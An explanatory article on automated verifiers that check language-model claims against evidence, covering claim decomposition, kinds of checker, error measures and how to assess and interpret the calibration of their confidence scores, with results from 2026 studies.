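# Automated claim and hallucination verifiers: calibrating their scores and weighing their verdicts as evidence

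## What does an automated verifier check, and what does its verdict say?

An automated verifier is a program that takes a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim. Many verifiers also return a score between 0 and 1. This score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are in fact supported.

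Developers build these programs mainly because large language models hallucinate. A hallucination can mean a statement that the model's source does not support or a statement that is false. Most verifiers test for support. For instance, a company that runs a chatbot over its own documents typically uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches passages relevant to the user's question and a language model writes an answer from them. A verifier then compares the answer with the passages before the user sees it. Researchers also use verifiers to score models on benchmarks and to provide a reward signal when they train models to be more factual. Related tools check whether the references in a bibliography exist.

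### From an answer to a score

Long answers are hard to grade as a whole because they can mix sound and unsound claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check machine-written biographies against Wikipedia, and found that about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They proposed splitting an answer into atomic facts (short statements that each carry one piece of information), finding evidence, judging each fact, and then combining the verdicts. This is still the standard design. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the same sequence, with a language model to split the answer, a search module and a verifier.

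An example that Tang and colleagues gave in *MiniCheck* (2024) shows the steps on a single sentence. A language model had summarised a broadcast interview. According to the summary, some airlines regard weather and labor problems as outside their control, and experts disagree. That splits into four claims:

1. Some airlines argue that weather is outside their control.
2. Some airlines argue that labor problems are outside their control.
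3. Experts disagree with the airlines about weather.
4. Experts disagree with the airlines about labor problems.

The evidence here is the transcript, so it does not have to be retrieved. A speaker named Lin says airlines will blame both weather and labor, and another, Trippler, answers, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." The transcript supports claims 1, 2 and 4 but not claim 3, because Trippler concedes the point about weather. A verifier has to connect the two speakers' remarks to notice this, and the summary reads well despite the unsupported claim.

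What score should the sentence get? For Min and colleagues it is the share of facts that the source supports. If A is the list of facts in an answer y, and C the chosen source,

f(y) = (1/|A|) × (number of facts in A that C supports),

which gives 3/4. Tang and colleagues apply a stricter rule when they split sentences: one unsupported fact makes the whole sentence unsupported. Other pipelines work with scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. One that appears in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) rates each claim from 0 to 1 and takes the mean. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, take either the mean or the minimum, and they point out the trouble with any such summary: someone who learns that an answer rates 0.7 still has no idea which sentence to distrust. Averaging also treats all facts as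 equally important, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. A drug's dose and the name of its manufacturer would count the same.

When an answer comes without a source, the verifier has to find one, and designs differ a lot in how they do this. One pipeline in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* runs up to five rounds of Google searches per claim. Another skips the search for any claim on which its confidence exceeds 0.995, so some of its verdicts rest on no retrieved evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model write encyclopedia articles and then checks them, searches on the subject's name alone so that an article's wording cannot influence the evidence used to check it.

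The splitting step isn't always needed. Tang and colleagues tested checkers on their benchmark with and without it. Splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered their own best checker's by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Splitting still helps to locate an error within a sentence, and sometimes to find the right documents.

### The kinds of verifier

The oldest design uses a classifier built for natural language inference. The classifier reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and returns one of three labels: "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if neither holds. To use the classifier as a verifier, one enters the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. However, the standard training sets for natural language inference contain few examples like a model's claim whose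 support is scattered across a long document.

In their paper *MiniCheck*, Tang and colleagues tried to fix that by training a checker of the same name on better data. For each atomic fact in a claim, they had GPT-4 write a pair of sentences that establish the fact only when read together, and then a document containing all the pairs. Leaving one sentence out produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. They trained a small model (770 million parameters) on about 14,000 examples made in this and a related way, plus 21,000 from an existing entailment set. MiniCheck gives each claim a score and counts it as "supported" if the score is above 0.5. If there are several documents, it checks the claim against each and keeps the highest score. In 2024 it came within a point of GPT-4 on a benchmark, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. A seven-billion-parameter successor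 does somewhat better on the same benchmark, at 77.4% according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*.

A general-purpose language model can also do the job with only a prompt, and is then usually called an LLM judge. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) instructed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to answer "supported" only if the evidence states or directly entails every materially important part of the claim. A missing part, a wrong number or name, too broad a scope or an added causal link all meant "not supported". They told the model not to use outside knowledge and to answer in one word. It gave no probability with its answer, because the provider's interface rejects requests for one on this model. One can ask a judge to state its confidence in words, but Do Rosario and Atef decline to put such a statement in the same table as a probability that a model computes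 over its labels.

Decision models choose from a fixed list of labels and return a probability for each, without writing any text. The one that Do Rosario and Atef tested, TypeSafe's jev, cost about five cents per thousand claims, against $8.93 for Astra. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with another OpenAI model, gpt-6-sol, on several kinds of error. The results depended heavily on the kind of error, so a model's good record at one kind of checking is poor evidence of how well it does another. In comparing an answer with its source, jev and gpt-6-sol both reached about 82.6% balanced accuracy (a measure explained below). In checking whether an answer had followed its instructions, jev fell to 61.8%, while gpt-6-sol reached 78.9%.

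Citation checkers instead take a reference from a bibliography and look for a matching title, author list and year in a database of published works. A match shows that the work exists, but not that it supports the sentence citing it. A failed match may mean an invented reference, a typing error or a gap in the database.

Some detectors consult no source. They ask the same model the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree, on the theory that a model will repeat a fact it has learned, but its answers will vary if it is making something up. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, drew 20 extra answers and scored each sentence of the original by how many of them failed to support it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped ten answers by meaning and computed the entropy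 of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is a group's share of the answers. In their example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. If six of ten answers name G12C and four name G12D, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero, whether they name G12C or G12D. Farquhar and colleagues state clearly that the method does not catch errors a model makes consistently.

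Agreement between samples is only one of the signals that come from the model itself. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 16 detectors that use such signals by whether they need access to the output text alone, the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or its internal activations. None of these signals is equivalent to a document-based verifier's verdict of "supported", because they are calculated without evidence.

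### The labels

The simplest scheme has two labels, supported and not supported, but many systems use more. Bespoke Labs' documentation distinguishes claims that a document supports, refutes or leaves unverifiable, which correspond to the standard entailment labels. The annotators for *FActScore* could also mark a fact as irrelevant to the question. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has four labels: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. Scoring, however, usually groups together every label except "supported". Tang and colleagues dropped the contradiction label because contradictions are rare in their benchmark.

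A "Not-supported" verdict can mean that the source contradicts the claim or only that it doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts that annotators had marked "Not-supported" in biographies written by PerplexityAI, a search-based system. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. For another seven, the annotator had to read the whole page, and often Wikipedia just had no information on the matter. One biography said the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which may be true, but his page doesn't mention any donations. The *LLMpedia* project therefore separates claims that the evidence contradicts from those it doesn't address.

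Under the two-label scheme, a claim that is true but absent from the document counts as "not supported". Do Rosario and Atef state this as the convention for their whole comparison. The rule suits the operator of a document-based chatbot, who wants answers that come from the documents. A verifier that drew on its own memory would let through the unsourced material it was meant to keep out. A "not supported" claim may therefore still be true, and a "supported" claim may be false if the document itself is wrong.

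### Verdicts against gold labels

Researchers test a verifier by comparing its verdicts with gold labels, the judgements of human annotators on the same claims. They usually use LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues assembled from ten existing datasets; an eleventh, RAGTruth, came later. Each entry has a document, a claim and a yes-or-no label. The documents include news articles, meeting transcripts, web pages and Wikipedia passages, and language models wrote most of the claims. According to the benchmark's page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, it does not cover answers a model gives from memory.

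Do Rosario and Atef drew 45 claims from each of the eleven datasets, 495 in all. Their paper reports rates, from which one can reconstruct the counts for GPT-6 Astra:

| | Gold label: supported | Gold label: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: supported** | 218 | 28 | 246 |
| **Verdict: not supported** | 79 | 170 | 249 |
| **Total** | 297 | 198 | 495 |

The common measures all come from these cells. The same reconstruction works for jev.

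| Measure | Definition | GPT-6 Astra | jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all claims that are supported | 297/495 = 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Sensitivity | Share of supported claims with the verdict "supported" | 218/297 = 73.4% | 81.8% |
| Specificity | Share of unsupported claims with the verdict "not supported" | 170/198 = 85.9% | 76.8% |
| False-verification rate | Share of unsupported claims with the verdict "supported" | 28/198 = 14.1% | 23.2% |
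| Verified precision | Share of "supported" verdicts that are right | 218/246 = 88.6% | 84.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | 79.6% | 79.3% |

Sensitivity and verified precision are easy to confuse because both have 218 as the numerator. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the verifier passes, while verified precision is the share of passed claims that are supported, which is the relevant figure for a reader looking at a green tick. Verified precision depends on the base rate, so if fewer of the incoming claims are supported, a larger share of what the same verifier passes will be unsupported. In the bottom row of Astra's counts, 79 of the 249 "not supported" verdicts fell on claims that annotators considered supported, so nearly a third of its rejections on this sample were mistakes.

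Balanced accuracy keeps a verifier from scoring well by always giving the more common answer, but it also depends on how the data are pooled. The share of supported claims varies widely between datasets (41 of 45 in RAGTruth, 7 of 45 in FactCheck-GPT). Astra's score falls from 79.6% to 73.8% if balanced accuracy is computed separately for each of the eleven datasets and then averaged, as published figures for the benchmark normally are. Both Do Rosario and Atef work for a company that sells claim verification, and they have released their predictions for others to check.

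A verifier that returns scores can also be judged without choosing a cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank claims no better than chance, and a value of 1 means they separate the two groups perfectly. The AUROC for jev is 0.868.

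All of this assumes that the gold labels are correct, and some are not. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, eleven of which make up LLM-AggreFact. It found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 examples (9.1%) whose correct label was debatable. These counts are probably too low, because people inspected only examples where at least one language model had disagreed with the original label. In one set of news summaries, the number of "unsupported" examples fell from 47 to 21 after correction. The cleaning also moved a version of MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine models. Bad labels could easily produce a gap of a point or two between verifiers.

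### Two errors, two prices

Astra and jev are nearly tied on balanced accuracy, but jev passes 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra passes 28. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of each mistake, which Do Rosario and Atef describe in terms of the product. Rejecting a supported claim leads to a retry, a second check by a more expensive model or a cautious note to the user. Passing an unsupported claim delivers a hallucination marked as approved, which is arguably worse than delivering it unmarked.

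Liu and colleagues found a starker case, in which two verifiers had about the same balanced accuracy but made very different errors. They count "hallucinated" as the positive class, so the false negatives in their tables, which are hallucinations the judge missed, are false verifications. On answers checked against a source, the decision model pplx and gpt-6-sol both reached a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. But pplx had a false-verification rate of 31.5% and wrongly rejected 3.2% of good answers, while gpt-6-sol had a false-verification rate of 5.9% and wrongly rejected 28.8%. At those rates, if 900 of 1,000 answers are good, pplx passes about 32 bad answers and rejects 29 good ones, while gpt-6-sol passes 6 bad answers and rejects 259 good ones. If a person reviews every rejection, switching from pplx to gpt-6-sol adds about nine needless reviews for each additional bad answer caught.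 A hospital might accept that tradeoff. Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, and few operators would choose that weighting.

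## What does it mean for a verifier's score to be calibrated?

An operator who knows what each kind of error costs can set the cut-off to match, for instance by passing only claims that have at most a 5% chance of being unsupported. A cut-off of 0.95 does that only if the verifier is calibrated, which means that

P(supported | score = s) = s

for every score s that it gives.

Calibration concerns only the set of claims that share a score, and we can count how often the claims in that set are supported. This is a weaker condition than requiring each score to be the probability that a particular claim follows from a particular document. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons not to require that. The first is that the exact text may already settle the label, in which case the only correct probabilities are 0 and 1. The second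 is that nobody could learn such a function without seeing every possible text.

To make a reliability diagram, one sorts labelled claims into bins of similar scores and plots the share of supported claims in each bin against the bin's average score. If the verifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error. Suppose a verifier scores 100 claims. It gives 60 of them a score of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are supported. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.3, and 16 (40%) are supported. The diagram has one point below the diagonal, at (0.9, 0.8), and one above it, at (0.3, 0.4). Both scores are too extreme, so the verifier is overconfident.

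The evidence for the lower point is weak, though. If 0.3 were exactly right, 16 or more of the 40 claims would be supported by chance about one time in nine. If 0.9 were exactly right, a shortfall as large as the one observed would occur by chance about one time in seventy.

### Measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into a single number, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal:

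ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b, N is the total number of claims, o_b is the share of claims in the bin that are supported, and c_b is the average score of all claims in the bin. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.10.

A verifier can have a low ECE and still be useless. Since 64 of the 100 claims are supported, a program that scored every claim 0.64 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help a reader tell supported claims from unsupported ones.

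The Brier score does separate the two programs. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome,

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (s_i − y_i)²,

where y_i is 1 if claim i is supported and 0 if not. The verifier gets 0.202 and the constant gets 0.230, and lower is better. Nor can a developer improve the Brier score by shading the probabilities. Suppose claims of some kind are supported with frequency q and the verifier scores them s. The expected squared error is

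q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is smallest at s = q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

By the same algebra, the Brier score of a whole test set is the sum of a squared calibration error and the variance that remains among claims with the same score. The verifier's Brier score is 0.010 + 0.192, and the constant's is 0 + 0.230. A model can therefore have the lower Brier score and still be less well calibrated, as Detommaso and colleagues note. The remaining variance also depends on the data. On a test set where 95% of claims are supported, a constant score of 0.95 gets a Brier score of 0.048, so Brier scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

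Log loss is another proper scoring rule:

Log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y_i ln s_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − s_i)]

Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident errors more heavily. An unsupported claim scored 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum but 4.6 to the log-loss sum, and one scored exactly 1 makes log loss infinite. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used both measures as rewards for training automated judges, avoids this by limiting scores to between 0.001 and 0.999 when computing log loss. The choice of limit can largely determine the result. Do Rosario and Atef computed a log loss of 1.133 for the decision model jev on their 495 claims, and 62% of it came from ten claims where jev gave the correct answer a probability of zero. Since jev reports only two decimals, a reported zero could stand for anything below 0.005. With a limit of about that size,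 the log loss falls to 0.544.

None of these measures gives the direction of the error. The calibration slope does. It is the b in

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)),

where P is the probability that a claim scored s is supported, and one fits a and b to labelled claims. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too timid. In the example b is 0.59. A slope of 1 does not prove calibration, because it leaves out any shift that affects all scores alike. If claims scored 0.8 were supported half the time, and claims scored 0.5 a fifth of the time, the slope would be exactly 1. The shift would appear in a, which ought to be zero.

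The table compares the verifier with two alternatives on the same 100 claims: one whose scores match the observed frequencies, and the constant.

| Measure | Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 | Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 | Always 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.202 | 0.192 | 0.230 |
| Log loss | 0.605 | 0.569 | 0.653 |
| Calibration slope | 0.59 | 1 | undefined |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

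### How the bins change the result

Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 claims go in one bin, the average score is 0.66, the share supported is 0.64, and the ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.02, because the excess at the top cancels the shortfall at the bottom. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that ECE underestimates calibration error in this way for some models and datasets, even with 15 bins.

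But adding bins leaves fewer claims in each. A bin that holds a single claim scored 0.7 will show a gap of 0.3 or 0.7, however good the verifier is. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives a small example in which adding bins leaves half of them empty and two with one item each. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that ECE can overestimate the true error, and that the least biased number of bins depends on sample size. It also found that bins holding equal numbers of items generally gave less bias than bins of equal width.

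Bins that each hold the same number of claims can split up identical scores. Jev's scores pile up at 0 and 1, which is why do Rosario and Atef chose such bins, but 86 claims had a score of exactly zero, and the procedure put 50 of them in the lowest bin and the rest in the next. They got an ECE of 0.099 with ten bins and 0.107 with fifteen. A difference of 0.01 between two published ECEs is therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration, especially if the two were calculated with different bins.

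Papers also differ in what they bin. Liu and colleagues, like many others, bin the confidence in the verdict, max(s, 1 − s), rather than the probability of one label, and compare it with the share of verdicts that are correct. This can hide an error. For example, if claims scored 0.2 are supported 30% of the time, claims scored 0.8 are supported 90% of the time, and the two groups are the same size, every score is too low by 0.1. But the confidence is 0.8 for every claim, and the verdicts are correct 70% of the time in the first group and 90% in the second, or 80% overall. The confidence version of ECE is therefore zero, while the version defined above is 0.10.

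### Ranking claims and recognising mistakes

Changing the example's scores from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.4 repairs the calibration but leaves AUROC at 0.71, because the claims stay in the same order. Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and an operator may care about only one of them. Someone with time to check the 50 most doubtful claims in a report only needs a good ranking, while someone who multiplies the score by the loss from an error needs calibrated scores.

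The third property is that the verifier's confidence is higher when its verdict is right than when it is wrong. This matters when a verifier that is cheap to run passes its uncertain cases to a better one. Selective AUROC measures this property as the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half.

A verifier can be calibrated and rank claims well, yet have a selective AUROC no better than chance. Suppose it scores 50 claims 0.9, of which 45 are supported, and 50 claims 0.1, of which 5 are supported. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.90. But every verdict has the same confidence, 0.9, so confidence doesn't distinguish the ten mistakes from the 90 correct verdicts, and selective AUROC is 0.5. An operator who wanted to send the most doubtful fifth of the cases to a person would have to pick them at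 random. Real verifiers are seldom this bad, but jev, whose AUROC is 0.868, has a selective AUROC of only 0.722, as measured by Do Rosario and Atef. They warn against quoting the higher figure to support a scheme for routing claims.

### Where the number comes from

Any number between 0 and 1 can go into these formulas, and verifiers produce their numbers in very different ways. The most direct kind of score is the label probability returned by an entailment classifier or a decision model, which Do Rosario and Atef call native. Its meaning depends on which label the developer reads. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tests one detector that reports one minus the probability of "contradiction". Applied to a claim and a document, that formula would give a high score to a claim the document never mentions.

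A language model that writes text has no such output, but a developer can use the probabilities it assigns to its next token (a word or part of a word). In the method known as P(True), one asks the model whether an answer is correct and computes

score = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")).

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, and spreads the rest over other tokens, the score is 0.75.

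Token probabilities depend heavily on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had given to questions from four datasets and varied only the text before each answer when measuring its probability. The probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change was not just one of scale. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the context reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower ECE. By comparison, changing how ECE was estimated moved the difference between the two by at most 0.027. Kim and Kang studied question answering, not claim checking, but their finding probably applies to verifiers too. A developer who rewords a verifier's prompt should assume that the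 old calibration results no longer hold.

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for a number, but models tend to answer with a few round ones. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Models still preferred round numbers on unusual scales such as 0 to 73, but every model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100.

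Such coarse scores leave an operator few cut-offs to choose from. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had the model Qwen3-32B label the sentiment of film reviews, and it used only eight confidence values. Discarding the least confident 23.6% of its answers left accuracy at 97.9%, but reaching 98% meant moving to the next cut-off and discarding 39.7%. They got a finer score from the same replies by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. With that score, reaching 98% meant discarding only 28.1%. However, this method requires access to the token probabilities, and an operator who has them has less reason to ask the model for a number.

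Agreement between samples, which the source-free detectors described earlier rely on, can also be scored as the share of repeated answers that match. With four samples, this score has very few possible values, which can badly distort comparisons between methods. Agreement ranked first of five methods when Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of answers discarded and joined the points with straight lines, but last when they drew steps, which credit a method only with cut-offs that exist.

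A score of 0.8 may be a trained classifier's probability for the label "supported", the weight a model puts on the word "True" after a certain prompt, a number it tends to write, or four matching answers out of five. These are different quantities, and a cut-off chosen for one has no meaning for another. Liu and colleagues caution that their own comparison mixes label probabilities from decision models with gpt-6-sol's estimates of itself. Do Rosario and Atef refuse to tabulate stated confidence at all, which seems stricter than necessary, because one can test any of these numbers against the same gold labels and check how often claims scored 0.8 turn out to be supported. But two raw scores of 0.8 don't show that two verifiers are equally sure, and a low ECE applies to a model with a particular prompt and way of reading the score, not to the model alone.

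### Right on average, wrong for medicine

Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so overconfidence in some claims can offset underconfidence in others. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a language model that answers questions about US state capitals and supplies academic citations. Its confidence could be consistently too low for the capitals and too high for the citations, yet perfectly calibrated over the two combined.

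The same can happen to a verifier. Suppose it scores 200 claims 0.9 and 180 are supported, which matches the score exactly. Of the 160 claims from news articles, 152 (95%) are supported, but of the 40 from medical papers, only 28 (70%) are. A doctor who uses the tool only on medical papers and expects one claim in ten to be unsupported will find three in ten. The overall rate would also fall to 82.5% if half the claims scored 0.9 came from news and half from medicine, even though the verifier had not changed.

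The remedy in principle is to require calibration within each group g that matters:

P(supported | score = s, group = g) = s

The groups might be subjects, languages, document lengths or kinds of error, and a claim can belong to several at once, as a medical claim checked against a long document does. Multicalibration methods train for calibration across overlapping groups. The concern is practical, since Liu and colleagues found that overconfidence varied more with the dataset than with the model.

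Calibration can't be checked within every possible group, because each added group needs its own labelled claims at every level of score. Twenty separate groups with ten bins each and 50 claims per bin would take 10,000 labels. If the groups are made small enough, each claim becomes its own group, which brings back the probabilities of 0 and 1 that made the stronger definition unworkable. Someone therefore has to choose the groups, and a published calibration figure is relevant to a user only to the extent that the claims behind it resemble the user's own.

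### When annotators disagree

All of these definitions assume that each claim has one correct label, but people who read the same claim and the same document often reach different verdicts. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, had crowd workers check claims based on search queries against sections of Wikipedia articles. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.361. Annotators split between "supported" and "neutral" in 20,366 cases and between "supported" and "refuted" in 6,248. The more common disagreement was therefore about whether the evidence was sufficient to support the claim, which a two-label verifier also has to decide.

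Researchers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. *VeriTrail* (2025), for example, used the majority label as the final label for 81% of claims. If 60 of 100 annotators consider a claim supported, the final label is "supported" and doesn't show that the other 40 disagreed. Should a good verifier score that claim 0.6, or close to 1?

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue for 0.6. They used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each of a set of entailment problems that had divided earlier annotators. They imagined a perfect model that outputs the actual proportion of people choosing each label. Its most probable label is always the majority's, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower because people disagree, giving it an ECE of 0.25. An ordinary trained classifier had an ECE of 0.14, or 0.03 after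 a standard correction. By ECE, then, the perfect model is the worst of the three. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted proportions with the human ones item by item. On that measure, the standard correction reduced the classifier's average error only from 0.26 to 0.22.

Correcting scores against majority labels can make them match individual annotators' labels less well. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial dataset with a cluster of items on which 70% of annotators choose one label and 30% another. The majority vote on these items is always the same, so the correction pushes the model's confidence in that label towards 1. The correction reduced ECE against the majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased ECE against the label of a randomly drawn annotator from 6.26% to 9.64%.

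Li and colleagues argue that if a judge's score equals the share of people who would give a certain verdict, it is automatically calibrated to the verdict of a randomly chosen person. They trained judges to match such shares, which lowered the judges' calibration error. But the judges compared the quality of two answers, which is partly a matter of taste, and another language model simulated the people by playing different characters.

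Much of the dispute is about which event the score is a probability of. If the event is "most annotators would call this claim supported", a model that correctly estimates a 60 to 40 split in favour and reports 0.6 is underconfident, and ECE correctly penalises it. If the event is "the next competent reader would call it supported", 0.6 is correct. The second event is arguably closer to what someone publishing the claim wants to know, because a score near 1 would give no warning that four readers in ten will object.

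However, the spread of human judgements includes mistakes as well as real disagreement. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked four annotators to label 500 ChaosNLI items and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. On 188 items (37.6%), at least one label had lost the support of everyone who had given it. The items were unusually contentious, so the rate elsewhere is probably lower. Some disagreement remained after the review, with an average of 1.5 defensible labels per item. A verifier trained to match the raw spread would learn to reproduce the mistakes along with the real differences of opinion. Most datasets also have only a few annotators per claim, and three votes are too few to distinguish a 60–40 split from an 80–20 one.

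Clear instructions can remove some of the disagreement among annotators. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024), Baan, Fernández and colleagues draw on a distinction between annotation that records annotators' differing beliefs and annotation that prescribes one consistent reading. Verification is usually meant to be prescriptive. If the rule is that every material part of a claim must follow from the document, an annotator who overlooks a wrong date has made an error, not expressed an opinion. The rule gives less guidance on which parts are material, so for that question the spread of careful annotators' judgements may be the best available target for calibration.

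The same paper argues that one number cannot express both human disagreement and the chance that the model is wrong. It proposes using the probabilities to represent variation among people and a separate method, such as a second model trained to predict errors, to estimate the verdict's reliability. Most current verifiers return a single score, so a 0.5 may mean that readers would divide evenly over the claim or that the verifier could not interpret a table. Rewording the claim might fix the first problem, but the second calls for a better verifier or a person who can read the table.

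## How well calibrated are current verifiers?

Most verifiers tested in 2026 are overconfident, and their calibration error depends more on the material being checked than on the verifier. In the broadest test, from October 2026, Liu and colleagues compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol on 9,852 items from six datasets. Each item is a whole answer, document or chain of reasoning, and the models had to say whether it contained one specified type of error. The five types were contradicting known facts, inventing facts, departing from a source, contradicting itself, and ignoring an instruction. The models received a source document only when checking for departures from a source, so only that task resembles checking a claim against evidence.

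Liu and colleagues measured ECE on the confidence in each verdict, using ten bins. ECE was between 0.083 and 0.136 for the decision models jev, d1, clef and pplx, 0.157 for gpt-6-sol, and 0.187 for gpt-6-luna, OpenAI's decision model. Average confidence exceeded accuracy for all six, by 0.04 to 0.12 for the first four and by 0.16 and 0.18 for the two OpenAI models. The ranking was the same with other ways of binning.

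The calibration slope shows the same pattern. It was below 1 in 21 of the 25 combinations of decision model and error type. The median slope was 0.36 for gpt-6-sol, 0.44 for gpt-6-luna, between 0.54 and 0.58 for jev, d1 and pplx, and 0.96 for clef.

The confidence scores from gpt-6-sol are hard to use in practice because nearly all of them are high. It gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts contained 69% of its errors, compared with the 88% expected if its confidence carried no information. A reader who trusted only those verdicts would therefore avoid just 31% of the errors. Only 25% of clef's verdicts had confidence that high, and they contained 10% of its errors. An operator could use clef's confidence to decide which verdicts to accept, but would need another way to settle the remaining three-quarters of the items.

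### The material matters more than the model

Liu and colleagues computed average confidence minus accuracy for each decision model on each dataset. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in this gap, the model explained 15%, and particular pairings of the two explained the remaining 27%. The table shows averages over the five decision models.

| Type of error | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Selective AUROC |
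|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from the source | 0.07 | 0.093 | 0.74 |
| Contradicts known facts | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.70 |
| Invents facts | 0.08 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.13 | 0.136 | 0.70 |
| Ignores an instruction | 0.14 | 0.145 | 0.64 |

On average, the models did best at checking against a source, which is encouraging because the verifiers that do this matter most here. But gpt-6-luna did badly on that task. It rejected 70% of the good answers, and at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95 it was right less than half the time. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.31. This problem would not have been apparent from its results on invented facts, where it was the most accurate of the decision models.

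The dataset probably matters so much partly because datasets differ in how visible their errors are, and a model's confidence doesn't fall enough when the errors are hard to see. All the source-checking items came from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people had marked up passage by passage. The decision model pplx caught 96% of the answers with three or more bad passages, but only 57% of those with one. Its balanced accuracy also depended heavily on which model had written the answer. It was 85% on answers by Meta's Llama 2 models and 54%, barely better than chance, on answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For gpt-6-sol the two figures were 78% and 80%. Every model that wrote those answers is now several years old. If newer chatbots make fewer and subtler mistakes, as seems likely, a calibration figure from RAGTruth could overstate how well calibrated a verifier like pplx is on their answers.

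The 58% is limited evidence. Two of the five error types each came from a single dataset, so a difference between types may be a difference between datasets. Liu and colleagues also used only one prompt per task. Still, it is fairly clear from the comparison that a few hundred labelled examples of a buyer's own material are more useful than a ranking of vendors by ECE.

### Jev on 495 claims

Do Rosario and Atef, also in October 2026, tested jev's calibration on individual claims, using the 495 on which they compared it with GPT-6 Astra. The calibration results cover only jev because Astra gives no probability. Their employer, CustomGPT.ai, sells a retrieval product, so it has a commercial interest in cheap checking.

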